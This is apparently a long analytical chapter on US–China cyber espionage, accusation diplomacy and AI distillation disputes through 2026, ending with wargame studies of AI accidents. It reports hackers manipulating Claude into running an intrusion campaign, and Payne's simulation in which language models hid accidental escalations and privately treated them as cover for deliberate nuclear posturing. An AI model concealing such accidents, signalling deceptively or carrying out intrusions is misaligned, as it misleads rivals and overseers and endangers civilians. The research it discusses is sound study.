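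The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith thought the leaks did harm, and in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft* (Goldsmith, 2015) he criticised the administration for publicising a threat it had not decided to carry out. A government that does this repeatedly teaches its rival to ignore its threats. This time China took the threat seriously enough to send a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington in September. Fortune (2015) reported that the two sides made a breakthrough in an all-night meeting and that American officials then held back the sanctions to avoid spoiling Xi Jinping's visit.

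Obama and Xi announced the agreement on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how both sides had handled these requests, and the governments would set up a hotline for disputes about them.

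Xi could accept this wording without admitting anything, because it bound both countries equally and China had always denied stealing trade secrets. It also required no change from the United States, which said it did not spy for commercial gain. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (The White House, 2015), Xi asked Washington to raise its concerns through existing channels and not to politicise them. Obama said he would watch whether actions followed the words, and that he could still impose sanctions for past or future thefts.

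The promise had two large gaps. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and the word "knowingly" allowed Beijing to blame any theft on private hackers. The promise also depended on the thief's purpose, which a victim can rarely know. FireEye found Chinese groups taking data on navigation technology that could have served the armed forces as well as industry. A stolen AI model would raise the same problem, since the thief's government could use it for both military and commercial purposes.

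### Fewer intrusions, and a dispute about the cause

FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them into American organisations' networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

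The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. Some in the Obama administration credited the indictments instead. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage, pointed to them when MIT Technology Review asked about the decline. The timing is consistent with that explanation. It also suggests that exposure alone did little, because the April 2014 figure came fourteen months after the APT1 report named Unit 61398.

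Xi's domestic reforms fit the timing almost as well. He took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state computers to steal for private clients. FireEye lists these reforms alongside public exposure and American pressure, and does not try to separate their effects. One company's records probably cannot separate them, because the indictments and the reforms came within months of each other.

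The fall may also have been smaller than it looked. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, and victims often take months to discover one, so the figures for early 2016 were probably too low. Some hackers had become harder to detect. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group built replacements designed to avoid detection. Another group stopped breaking into American organisations and switched to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

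Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Even so, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise. An intrusion did not necessarily break that promise, since the hackers might have wanted military secrets.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later U.S. prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking dozens of companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from restraint. The change from army hackers to the security ministry also suggests that China responded to the 2014 indictments by moving some of the work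 to another agency.

China also had ways to obtain secrets without hacking. Fortune (2018) describes the case of Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer accused of inviting experts from American aviation companies to give university talks in China so that he could recruit them. The 2015 promise did not cover such recruitment. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) concludes that when American investigators exposed a Chinese talent programme as a route for stealing secrets, Beijing hid the practice rather than ending it.

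### A private admission in Geneva

By 2024 American officials were more worried about attacks on infrastructure than about stolen designs. A hacking group that researchers call Volt Typhoon had broken into American ports, water utilities and airports. In February the United States and its allies reported that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They believed China was preparing to disrupt these services in a war.

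Washington also complained in private. According to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told China's foreign minister that April that holding civilian infrastructure at risk was dangerous and escalatory. Beijing denied any connection to Volt Typhoon, and in October its foreign ministry repeated a claim by Chinese cybersecurity bodies that the group was an international gang of extortionists (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024)).

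In December 2024, about a dozen officials from the two countries met in Geneva for half a day. *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (*The Wall Street Journal*, April 2025) revealed the meeting. The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how close the intrusions into U.S. infrastructure were to an act of war. They also wanted to convey their doubt that Xi knew everything his hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, indicated in reply that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. He did not directly say China was responsible, but most of the American delegation took his words as a tacit admission and a warning.

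An admission can serve as a warning because hidden access to a port's computers deters nobody until the other side knows who has it and when they would use it. By linking the intrusions to Taiwan, Wang suggested that American intervention in a war over the island might trigger an attack. The admission revealed little else, because the Americans had already found the intrusions and believed that China was behind them.

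A public admission would have exposed years of Chinese denials as lies and, as Kurizaki's model suggests, made the warning harder for American leaders to heed. The Biden administration was about to leave office, but Donald Trump's transition team received a detailed summary. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought that Beijing wanted the new administration to understand the stakes, and that no Chinese official would have made such an admission without instructions from the top. If so, Wang had also answered the question about Xi. The Americans had suggested that subordinates might have acted alone, which gave Wang much the same way out that Khrushchev offered Eisenhower in 1960, but Wang did not take it.

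This account relies on unnamed Americans, who found the remarks somewhat ambiguous. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), China's foreign ministry called the report "complete disinformation" but added that China had complained to the United States about American attacks on Chinese infrastructure and American cyber cooperation with Taiwan's military. A diplomat who raised hacking and Taiwan in the same meeting might have seemed to link them when he meant only to list grievances. The American reading is more likely, since most of those present shared it and it surprised them, but such an indirect warning can easily mislead.

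The warning could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous even if both sides understood it. Americans who remember it may treat any failure at a port or water utility as the start of the threatened attack. Chinese commanders would have a reason to use the hidden access early, because they would know that American defenders were trying to find and remove it.

The Geneva delegations spent little time on Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese operation that had let hackers listen to the calls of senior American politicians. American officials regarded it, like the theft of the personnel records, as ordinary spying of the kind they did themselves.

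The leak four months later turned a private message into a public accusation during a new trade war. Beijing had to deny it, and Chinese diplomats now have a reason to speak even more vaguely in such meetings.

### China's own accusations

In 2014 China answered the American charges with general complaints about American spying, but by 2025 its agencies were publishing specific cases of their own. On 15 April 2025, the day after Beijing denied the Geneva report, police in Harbin said they were seeking three people, whom they described as NSA employees, for hacking the Asian Winter Games. Ten years earlier, an American security official had voiced concern that charging Chinese spies would lead China to "indict NSA guys".

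In August a Chinese industry association accused the United States of two cyberattacks that passed through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks*, 2025). The association may have named those countries to embarrass Washington in front of its friends. Later that month the United States and many of its allies, including Spain, jointly blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for intrusions around the world. China's foreign ministry dismissed the charge as politically motivated disinformation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025).

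China made its most serious accusation on 19 October 2025. The Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had stolen data from the phones of staff at the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's official time, and had then tried to get into the centre's internal systems. The ministry warned that tampering with the time signal could disrupt communications, finance and the power supply. The accusation closely resembled the American complaint about Volt Typhoon, because each government accused the other of preparing to attack services that civilians depend on.

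Outsiders could not confirm the ministry's account, but the accusation helped Beijing even among readers who doubted it. Snowden's documents had already shown that the NSA hacked Chinese networks, and each new case made American complaints about Chinese hacking look hypocritical. Unlike the United States in 2015, China did not threaten sanctions or propose an agreement when it made the accusation. Trump and Xi met in South Korea eleven days after the accusation and agreed on a trade truce.

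## AI espionage made public, 2025 and 2026

On 13 November 2025, two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed on their trade truce, the private American AI developer Anthropic made the next serious accusation of Chinese hacking. It announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. Anthropic later accused Chinese AI companies of copying Claude, and the US government made the same accusation. China denied it, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and a lead negotiator, has since claimed that one of these exposures helped Chinese leaders see how powerful AI is.

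### Thirty unnamed targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company noticed in mid-September and investigated for ten days. The hackers targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention.

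During those ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts, alerted the authorities and informed affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. It disclosed the espionage publicly about seven weeks later, which gave the victims time to repair their networks first. The hackers, however, must have noticed when their accounts stopped working.

Anthropic published little that others could check. It did not name any targets or explain why it had "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state. It also acknowledged that it could see only how the group had used Claude, and Claude's reports were unreliable because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. At the attack's peak, Claude had made thousands of requests in total,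 often several per second.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had released no technical indicators, such as internet addresses and file signatures, which defenders use to look for the same intruders in their own networks. Mandiant's 2013 report on Chinese army hackers had included more than 3,000. Dan Tentler, head of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that hackers could get so much work out of a model that often refused or failed ordinary users. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence.

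Tentler's doubt now looks mistaken. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that criminals, activists and state spies had all since run operations in which AI did most of the work. But this makes it harder to tell who was behind the 2025 operation. Anthropic had described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which would once have pointed to a state. By September 2026, the company thought that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In one of its newer cases, a group found several unknown flaws in a major security product. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that two members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

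Anthropic was more open about a Russian operation in the 2026 report. It published technical indicators, and Microsoft had already independently described one of the group's methods. The 2025 attribution to China is still supported only by Anthropic's own statements.

Neither government reacted strongly to the 2025 accusation. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, but the Trump administration does not seem to have publicly endorsed the attribution at the time. It had just made a truce with Beijing, and it faced little pressure to respond because the accusation named no victims. China routinely denies carrying out such operations, as Martin notes, and Anthropic had given it hardly any specific claims to rebut.

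### From a company's complaint to a White House memo

Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it does not require breaking into computers. The dispute began when American companies found Chinese rivals distilling American models.

In early February 2026 OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was copying its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. This time Anthropic explained its reasoning. It had traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and found that the activity it attributed to MiniMax fitted the company's published product plans. Outsiders could not inspect the underlying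 records, but the claims were specific enough for the accused companies to dispute.

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised that the administration would work with American companies to identify it (AP, 2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions against the companies responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

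An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. In the newsletter article *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) was sceptical for another reason, doubting that the American plan would worry Chinese laboratories at all.

The Next Web pointed out that the memo came three weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing. The meeting still went ahead. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking", in particular about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* links these talks to alarm over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious flaws in software used by banks and other companies.

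In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheap and capable model that quickly attracted American customers. The US government accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's model to build it and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and that the United States could impose sanctions for the theft. The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into Chinese firms' access to advanced American chips, according to Schwartz.

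### The advisory of 8 September and Beijing's denial

Two weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation. They named six companies and said the companies had extracted data from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The charge of "awareness" was more serious because it involved the Chinese state. The agencies made it in their summary and again at the start of their section on attribution, but gave no reason either time. The word is also vague. It could mean that Chinese officials approved the copying in advance, or only that they read about it in public reports in February.

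The advisory also contains a mistake that an accused company could use to discredit it. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. DeepSeek may still have copied other models on the list, but such an error does more damage to a government's credibility when it asks people to trust evidence it has not shown them.

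China's foreign ministry replied on 9 September. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, asked the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own scientists (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*). This let her reject the charge without discussing any of the companies. Beijing had suspended a working group on hacking when American prosecutors charged Chinese officers in 2014, but this time Mao called for closer cooperation on AI.

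### What users had sent to Kimi and DeepSeek

Anthropic followed with its misuse report on 10 September, accusing seven Chinese companies of distillation, including five of the six in the federal advisory. The table shows the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each company.

| Company | Anthropic, 23 February | Federal agencies, 8 September | Anthropic, 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
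| Alibaba | not named | named | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | named | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | named | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | named | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | not named | not named | over 400,000 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named | named, no total |
| SenseTime | not named | not named | named, no total |
| StepFun | not named | named | not named |

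Moonshot and DeepSeek evidently continued the copying for months after Anthropic had publicly accused them. Anthropic counted over 12 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about eighty times as many as it had reported in February. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, and the periods are not strictly comparable.

Anthropic and the federal agencies also disagree about which Anthropic models Moonshot used. The agencies wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic says Moonshot mostly used Opus, an older line of models. It mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable, apparently a failed attempt by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence, but readers cannot tell who is right because neither side has published its records.

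According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, its own model. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek, also a Chinese company, did the same with some of its customers, and both companies kept exchanges to train their models.

The customers did not know that an American company was receiving what they typed. One, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), gave Kimi data from hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities, and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. Another customer, an engineer for a large state-owned company, revealed valid passwords. Through DeepSeek, Anthropic received details of a Chinese police system that checked people's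 movements against their records. It also received credentials for the database of a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry.

A distillation campaign intended to take secrets from an American company also gave that company Chinese secrets. The report provided Beijing with a reason to complain about its own companies.

China's internet regulator acted on that grievance. Around 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reported that it had summoned all seven companies Anthropic named, then focused on these two. Officials had questioned staff but had not decided on any penalty. According to ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), officials wanted to know whether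 the companies had broken China's law on data transfers.

Alibaba was not the focus of the inquiry, although Anthropic blamed it for about four-fifths of the exchanges it counted. The regulator seems to have cared much more about Chinese data leaving the country than about American capabilities entering it. If the inquiry took place as described, it also bears on the charge that the Chinese government knew what the companies were doing. Officials may well have known that Chinese companies were copying Claude, but they probably would not have let those companies hand over footage of military sites.

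### From accusations to the summit

A few days after Anthropic's report, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in the internet regulator's journal. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that threatened China's critical infrastructure. As Martin points out, he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He was warning about what American models could do, which required no evidence of an incident. Chen also listed espionage and data leaks among the dangers of AI, but work on the article may have begun before Anthropic's report appeared, so it was not necessarily a response.

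Preparations for the summit continued throughout. On 8 September, the day of the federal advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". On 16 September he said that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. He was due to meet the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that weekend to discuss AI along with trade and rare earths.

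Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump agreed on the AI alert system. The regulator's inquiry had become public only a day or so before he arrived.

### Did exposing the leak help?

Bessent argued for exposure in an interview that Axios published on 3 October. He said Chinese leaders had not realised how powerful their country's open models were, which anyone can download and adapt. He said the episode in which Kimi sent sensitive data to Anthropic had "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

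He was in a good position to know, because he had discussed AI safety with He Lifeng before the summit. News of the leak would probably also have reached senior people in Beijing, since it involved the armed forces and the police. If the regulator did summon seven companies within two weeks, someone in Beijing took the leak seriously.

The two governments had agreed in May to start talking about AI, four months before Anthropic described the leak. They were already worried about what criminals and terrorists might do with advanced models, and Mythos had made that worry urgent. The summit had also been scheduled well before 10 September. The leak became public shortly before the agreement, but this timing does not show that it caused the agreement, and the talks might have reached the same result without it.

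Another remark in the interview further weakens the claim. The Taiwanese news report *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫* (張, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the Chinese had woken up over the past sixty days. Sixty days before the broadcast was early August, more than a month before Anthropic's report. Unless Chinese officials learned of the leak privately, their awakening must have begun for another reason. The release of Kimi K3 in July and the American reaction to it are plausible reasons.

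It is also unclear why the leak would convince anybody that a model is powerful. The leak showed that Moonshot valued Claude's answers and handled its customers' data carelessly. A Chinese official might conclude that domestic AI companies needed closer supervision, which is different from concluding that AI could escape human control. When Chen described the power of AI in his article, he cited Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

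Bessent had reasons to tell the story as he did. His government had accused China of large-scale theft while he was negotiating with Beijing, and critics could ask why he was rewarding China with a dialogue. If the theft had frightened Beijing into talking, the accusation and the dialogue no longer seemed to conflict. He may also have embellished the story. He said Kimi had sometimes sent PLA weapons plans to Anthropic, but the military case that Anthropic published from Kimi concerned surveillance. If he was instead repeating intelligence briefings, he revealed that the US government had seen more of the leaked data than Anthropic disclosed.

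The evidence shows only that two weeks of detailed public accusations did not prevent an agreement when both leaders had already committed themselves to the summit and Beijing had an easy way to save face. The agencies had accused companies and alleged only that the government probably knew, so China could dismiss the charge without punishing anybody for making it. The 2014 indictments were harder to overlook because they named serving military officers.

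The only Chinese response on record to the accusations of theft in February, April and July was denial, and the copying continued. Anthropic then showed that Chinese companies were leaking Chinese secrets, which seems to have prompted the inquiry that followed. A state that wants a rival government to restrain its companies may therefore get further by showing how their behaviour harms that government than by complaining about its own losses.

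This kind of disclosure can cut off a source of intelligence, a drawback that Carnegie and Carson would recognise. While Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Anthropic, the American company could see what some Chinese soldiers, police officers and engineers were working on. An intelligence agency with that access would probably have said nothing and kept watching. Anthropic blocked the traffic and described it publicly, so Chinese users now know to be more careful.

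### When a company makes the disclosure

In each of these cases, the company that made the accusation also held most of the evidence. Anthropic decides which records to describe, which victims to name and how much of its reasoning to explain, and no court or inspector examines its files before it publishes. Support from the US government may not be independent confirmation. The April memo promised that officials and AI companies would share information about distillation, so both may be relying on the same records. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts, and their reports are better support because they have their own logs, although both companies compete with the Chinese companies they accuse.

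A company can see activity on its own servers that a government cannot. Anthropic could therefore link requests to particular laboratories, and it could publish this without endangering a spy or an intercept. Officials could then discuss the matter openly, as they could after Mandiant's report in 2013. However, a company sees only its own systems, so it can show that a laboratory's staff used an account but not whether a minister had approved it. This matters to diplomats because, under the 2015 agreement, a government promised only that it would not "knowingly support" commercial theft.

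Anthropic also stood to gain from being believed. In its February post, it argued for limiting exports of advanced chips to China. It said that much of the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories came from copying American models, and so did not prove that such limits had failed, as some people thought. Chinese models were taking American customers because they were cheaper. In July the Trump administration considered banning the most advanced ones, a step that could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The September report's account of private data passing through Chinese companies gave customers another reason to avoid them.

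The company also had a political interest in showing that it could help the US government against China. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April the company was fighting the government in court because the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk". Bessent helped to repair the relationship.

A company's interests do not make its accusations false. Anthropic's 2025 admission that hackers had tricked Claude into attacking government agencies was embarrassing, though the company also used it to argue that defenders needed Claude's abilities. Beijing can point to these interests whenever it wants to avoid discussing the evidence. A company could answer the objection by letting independent investigators, ideally including some from countries not allied with the United States, examine its records. It would have to protect its customers' privacy and its detection methods.

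A government can time an accusation to suit its diplomacy, much as the Obama administration held back sanctions in 2015 to avoid spoiling Xi's visit. Companies publish on their own schedules. Anthropic had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025, and there is no evidence that it chose 10 September 2026 with the summit in mind. Federal agencies had already gone public, so the company did not draw its government into a dispute. But its report did determine what the dispute was about for the next two weeks, and news of the leaked military data reached Beijing just as officials were preparing Xi's trip.

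Chinese officials may not believe that Anthropic and the US government act separately. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, and in the same report it wrote that AI providers see things that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Its example was researchers who inadvertently reveal secrets to its models. A Chinese security official could reasonably read this as a description of an intelligence service. An accusation from Anthropic would then look like a move by the US government, even if nobody in the White House had seen it in advance.

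Relations were fairly calm in both November 2025 and September 2026, and neither government had to decide quickly whether an attack was under way. During a confrontation over Taiwan, an AI company might find that a Chinese group was using its model to explore the control systems of American ports. The company would need to warn its customers and the ports, and a blog post would reach them fastest. The same post would tell the American public that an attack might be coming, before the president had decided how to respond or asked Beijing for an explanation. The company could not undo the disclosure or offer China anything in return for stopping the operation.

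## AI accidents in simulated crises

Governments have little experience of AI accidents during a severe crisis, so researchers have simulated them. In some studies, language models play the leaders. Others recruit officials or military officers, or ask members of the public how they would respond to an imagined attack.

### Nuclear crises between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) against each other in simulated crises. Each pair played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. Both models then simultaneously chose a public signal and an action,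 which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

Accidents became possible once a model chose a nuclear-level action, the mildest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. In an accident, the simulation replaced the chosen action with an action one to three steps more severe. Payne meant this to represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an unauthorised act. The affected model received notice that the escalation was unintended, but its rival saw only the harsher action.

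Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. On 34 of those turns they affected the state the scenario cast as the aggressor, which took nuclear-level actions more often. According to Payne, the simulation prompted the models to consider signalling their accidents, and they could have done so in their public statements. None ever told its rival that an escalation was unintended. The paper does not print the wording of this prompt, which could matter a great deal. A model might respond differently if told that it may mention the accident than if warned that its rival could retaliate.

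The models' private reasoning sometimes treated an accident as useful. Claude wrote that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini's reasoning included a plan to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. On another occasion, Claude's reasoning raised the concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

The rules gave the models little reason to disclose accidents. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that explained an accident therefore mostly gave up an advantage, whereas a real leader who does so hopes to prevent a war that could kill millions. The explanation would also have come late, because a model learned of its accident at the end of a turn and its rival would not see its next statement until both had moved again.

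In the two worst accidents, GPT-5.2 chose an action just short of all-out nuclear war, and the simulation turned it into an attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Each attack ended the game, leaving no time for an explanation. Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out attack. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the simulation could only make an action harsher. Real malfunctions can also ground aircraft and stop missiles from firing, so the simulation exaggerates how often a failure looks like an attack.

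### Did the models misread their rivals?

The models tended to treat a rival's accident as deliberate. After an accident made one of Claude's actions more severe, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. People make the same error, and in a nuclear crisis it can lead one side to escalate in response to the other's accident.

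The evidence that the models were biased toward assuming intent is weaker than it looks, because a rival that assumed Claude's actions were deliberate would usually have been right. At the higher levels of escalation, Claude's actions were harsher than its signals 60 to 70% of the time. Accidents affected at most about 15% of nuclear-level moves, so most of these differences were probably deliberate.

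The simulation also encouraged suspicion by giving each model a record, headed "significant past deceptions", of the times its rival had gone far beyond its stated intentions. These entries could influence a model for ten turns or more. A large enough accident would have gone into the same record as a lie, so a model's later distrust of its rival would partly have reflected the simulation's label.

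Real accidents often leave better clues than the ones in Payne's games. The single unarmed missile that India fired into Pakistan in 2022 made no sense as an attack. In the games, an accident replaced one plausible military action with another, so nothing about it looked odd. The same difference may matter for AI failures. A rival may suspect a malfunction if a faulty system shuts down its dairy plants and museums, but it has much less reason to believe in an accident if the system shuts down its air defence radars during a standoff, because that is exactly the damage an attacker would want.

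### A misfire near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had human experts advise the American president in a fictional crisis in which an American AI weapon had killed people by mistake. The 214 experts had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, and worked in 48 teams. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American carrier group is near the Taiwan Strait, and boats of China's maritime militia, a force of fishermen and other civilian sailors, are manoeuvring dangerously close to it. The American navy has a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire without human approval.

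In the first round, the teams recommended rules for using the system. The president had told them to put American lives first, the ships second, and avoiding escalation third. Some teams learned that the system judged threats correctly 70 to 85% of the time, and others that the figure was 95 to 99%. This difference had no statistically significant effect on what they recommended.

The president then uses the system, whatever the team advised. A destroyer connected to it opens fire on the militia boats and causes many casualties. The organisers told the teams that the weapon had not performed as intended. In China, people call the dead fishermen heroes and demand that their government punish the United States. Some teams faced a Chinese government that called for calm while its boats withdrew, and others faced one that claimed control over the seas and airspace around Taiwan.

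The teams could pick any number of responses from a list that included attack, defence, diplomacy, economic punishment and cyber operations, but had no option for an apology, an explanation or a joint investigation. A team could still apologise by choosing "Diplomacy" and describing the apology in its written plan. The paper does not report how many teams did this, so its results do not establish whether experts would admit to such an accident. The paper does show that their choices depended on how China behaved after the misfire.

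The paper also reports that teams that had been aggressive in the first round acted aggressively 94% of the time in the second, compared with 65% for teams that had been restrained. However, Lamparth and colleagues counted even deterring, defending and gathering intelligence as aggressive. A team that apologised to Beijing, put its ships on the defensive and asked for more intelligence would have counted as more aggressive than conciliatory.

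The same study had three OpenAI models, all now obsolete, simulate teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. Payne likewise found that each model kept its own style whichever of the two leaders it played. If a government asks a model to imitate a particular foreign leader, the responses may therefore reflect the model's tendencies more than the leader's.

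In Lamparth's game, the experts always played the side that had caused the accident, and China's actions followed a script. Testing whether an explanation works would also require someone to play the government that receives it.

### Losing a machine and losing people

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains such differences. National security professionals played through a crisis in which an adversary shoots down an American military aircraft, which had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. Everything else stayed the same.

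According to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, but no team that lost a drone did. His survey experiments on military officers supported this finding. He argues that losing a drone provokes less anger and gives leaders less reason to weaken the enemy or prove their resolve.

The loss of a drone is also easier to hide than the loss of a pilot. Lin-Greenberg quotes an analysis of Cold War drones, according to which a drone's name plate "doesn't receive the same public attention as an American pilot in prison". In 1960 Khrushchev was able to put a captured American pilot on public trial. A state whose AI system has destroyed a rival's drone by mistake might therefore do better to explain the mistake privately, so that the rival can still choose to ignore the loss.

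These games involved deliberate attacks, so they do not directly show how a state would react to an accident. They suggest that a government that has lost only equipment may be willing to wait for an explanation. Lin-Greenberg's players held back because no one had been killed, so the games give less reason to expect restraint when a machine kills people. In Lamparth's scenario, Chinese fishermen are dead whether or not an American sailor fired. Lin-Greenberg also warns that leaders take more risks when they can send machines instead of people. If so, states will have more confrontations in which a machine can go wrong.

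A state could also hide its responsibility for an accident and hope that the victim never identifies it. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to uncertainty*, used a survey experiment to study public support for retaliation after cyberattacks and physical attacks. They argue that escalation depends less on the weapon used or the damage done than on the attack's covertness, meaning how certain the victim is about the attacker's identity and how long it takes to find out. An accident notice removes both protections by telling the victim at once who was responsible. The state that sends it has to hope that its innocent motive will calm the victim more than doubt about the culprit would have.

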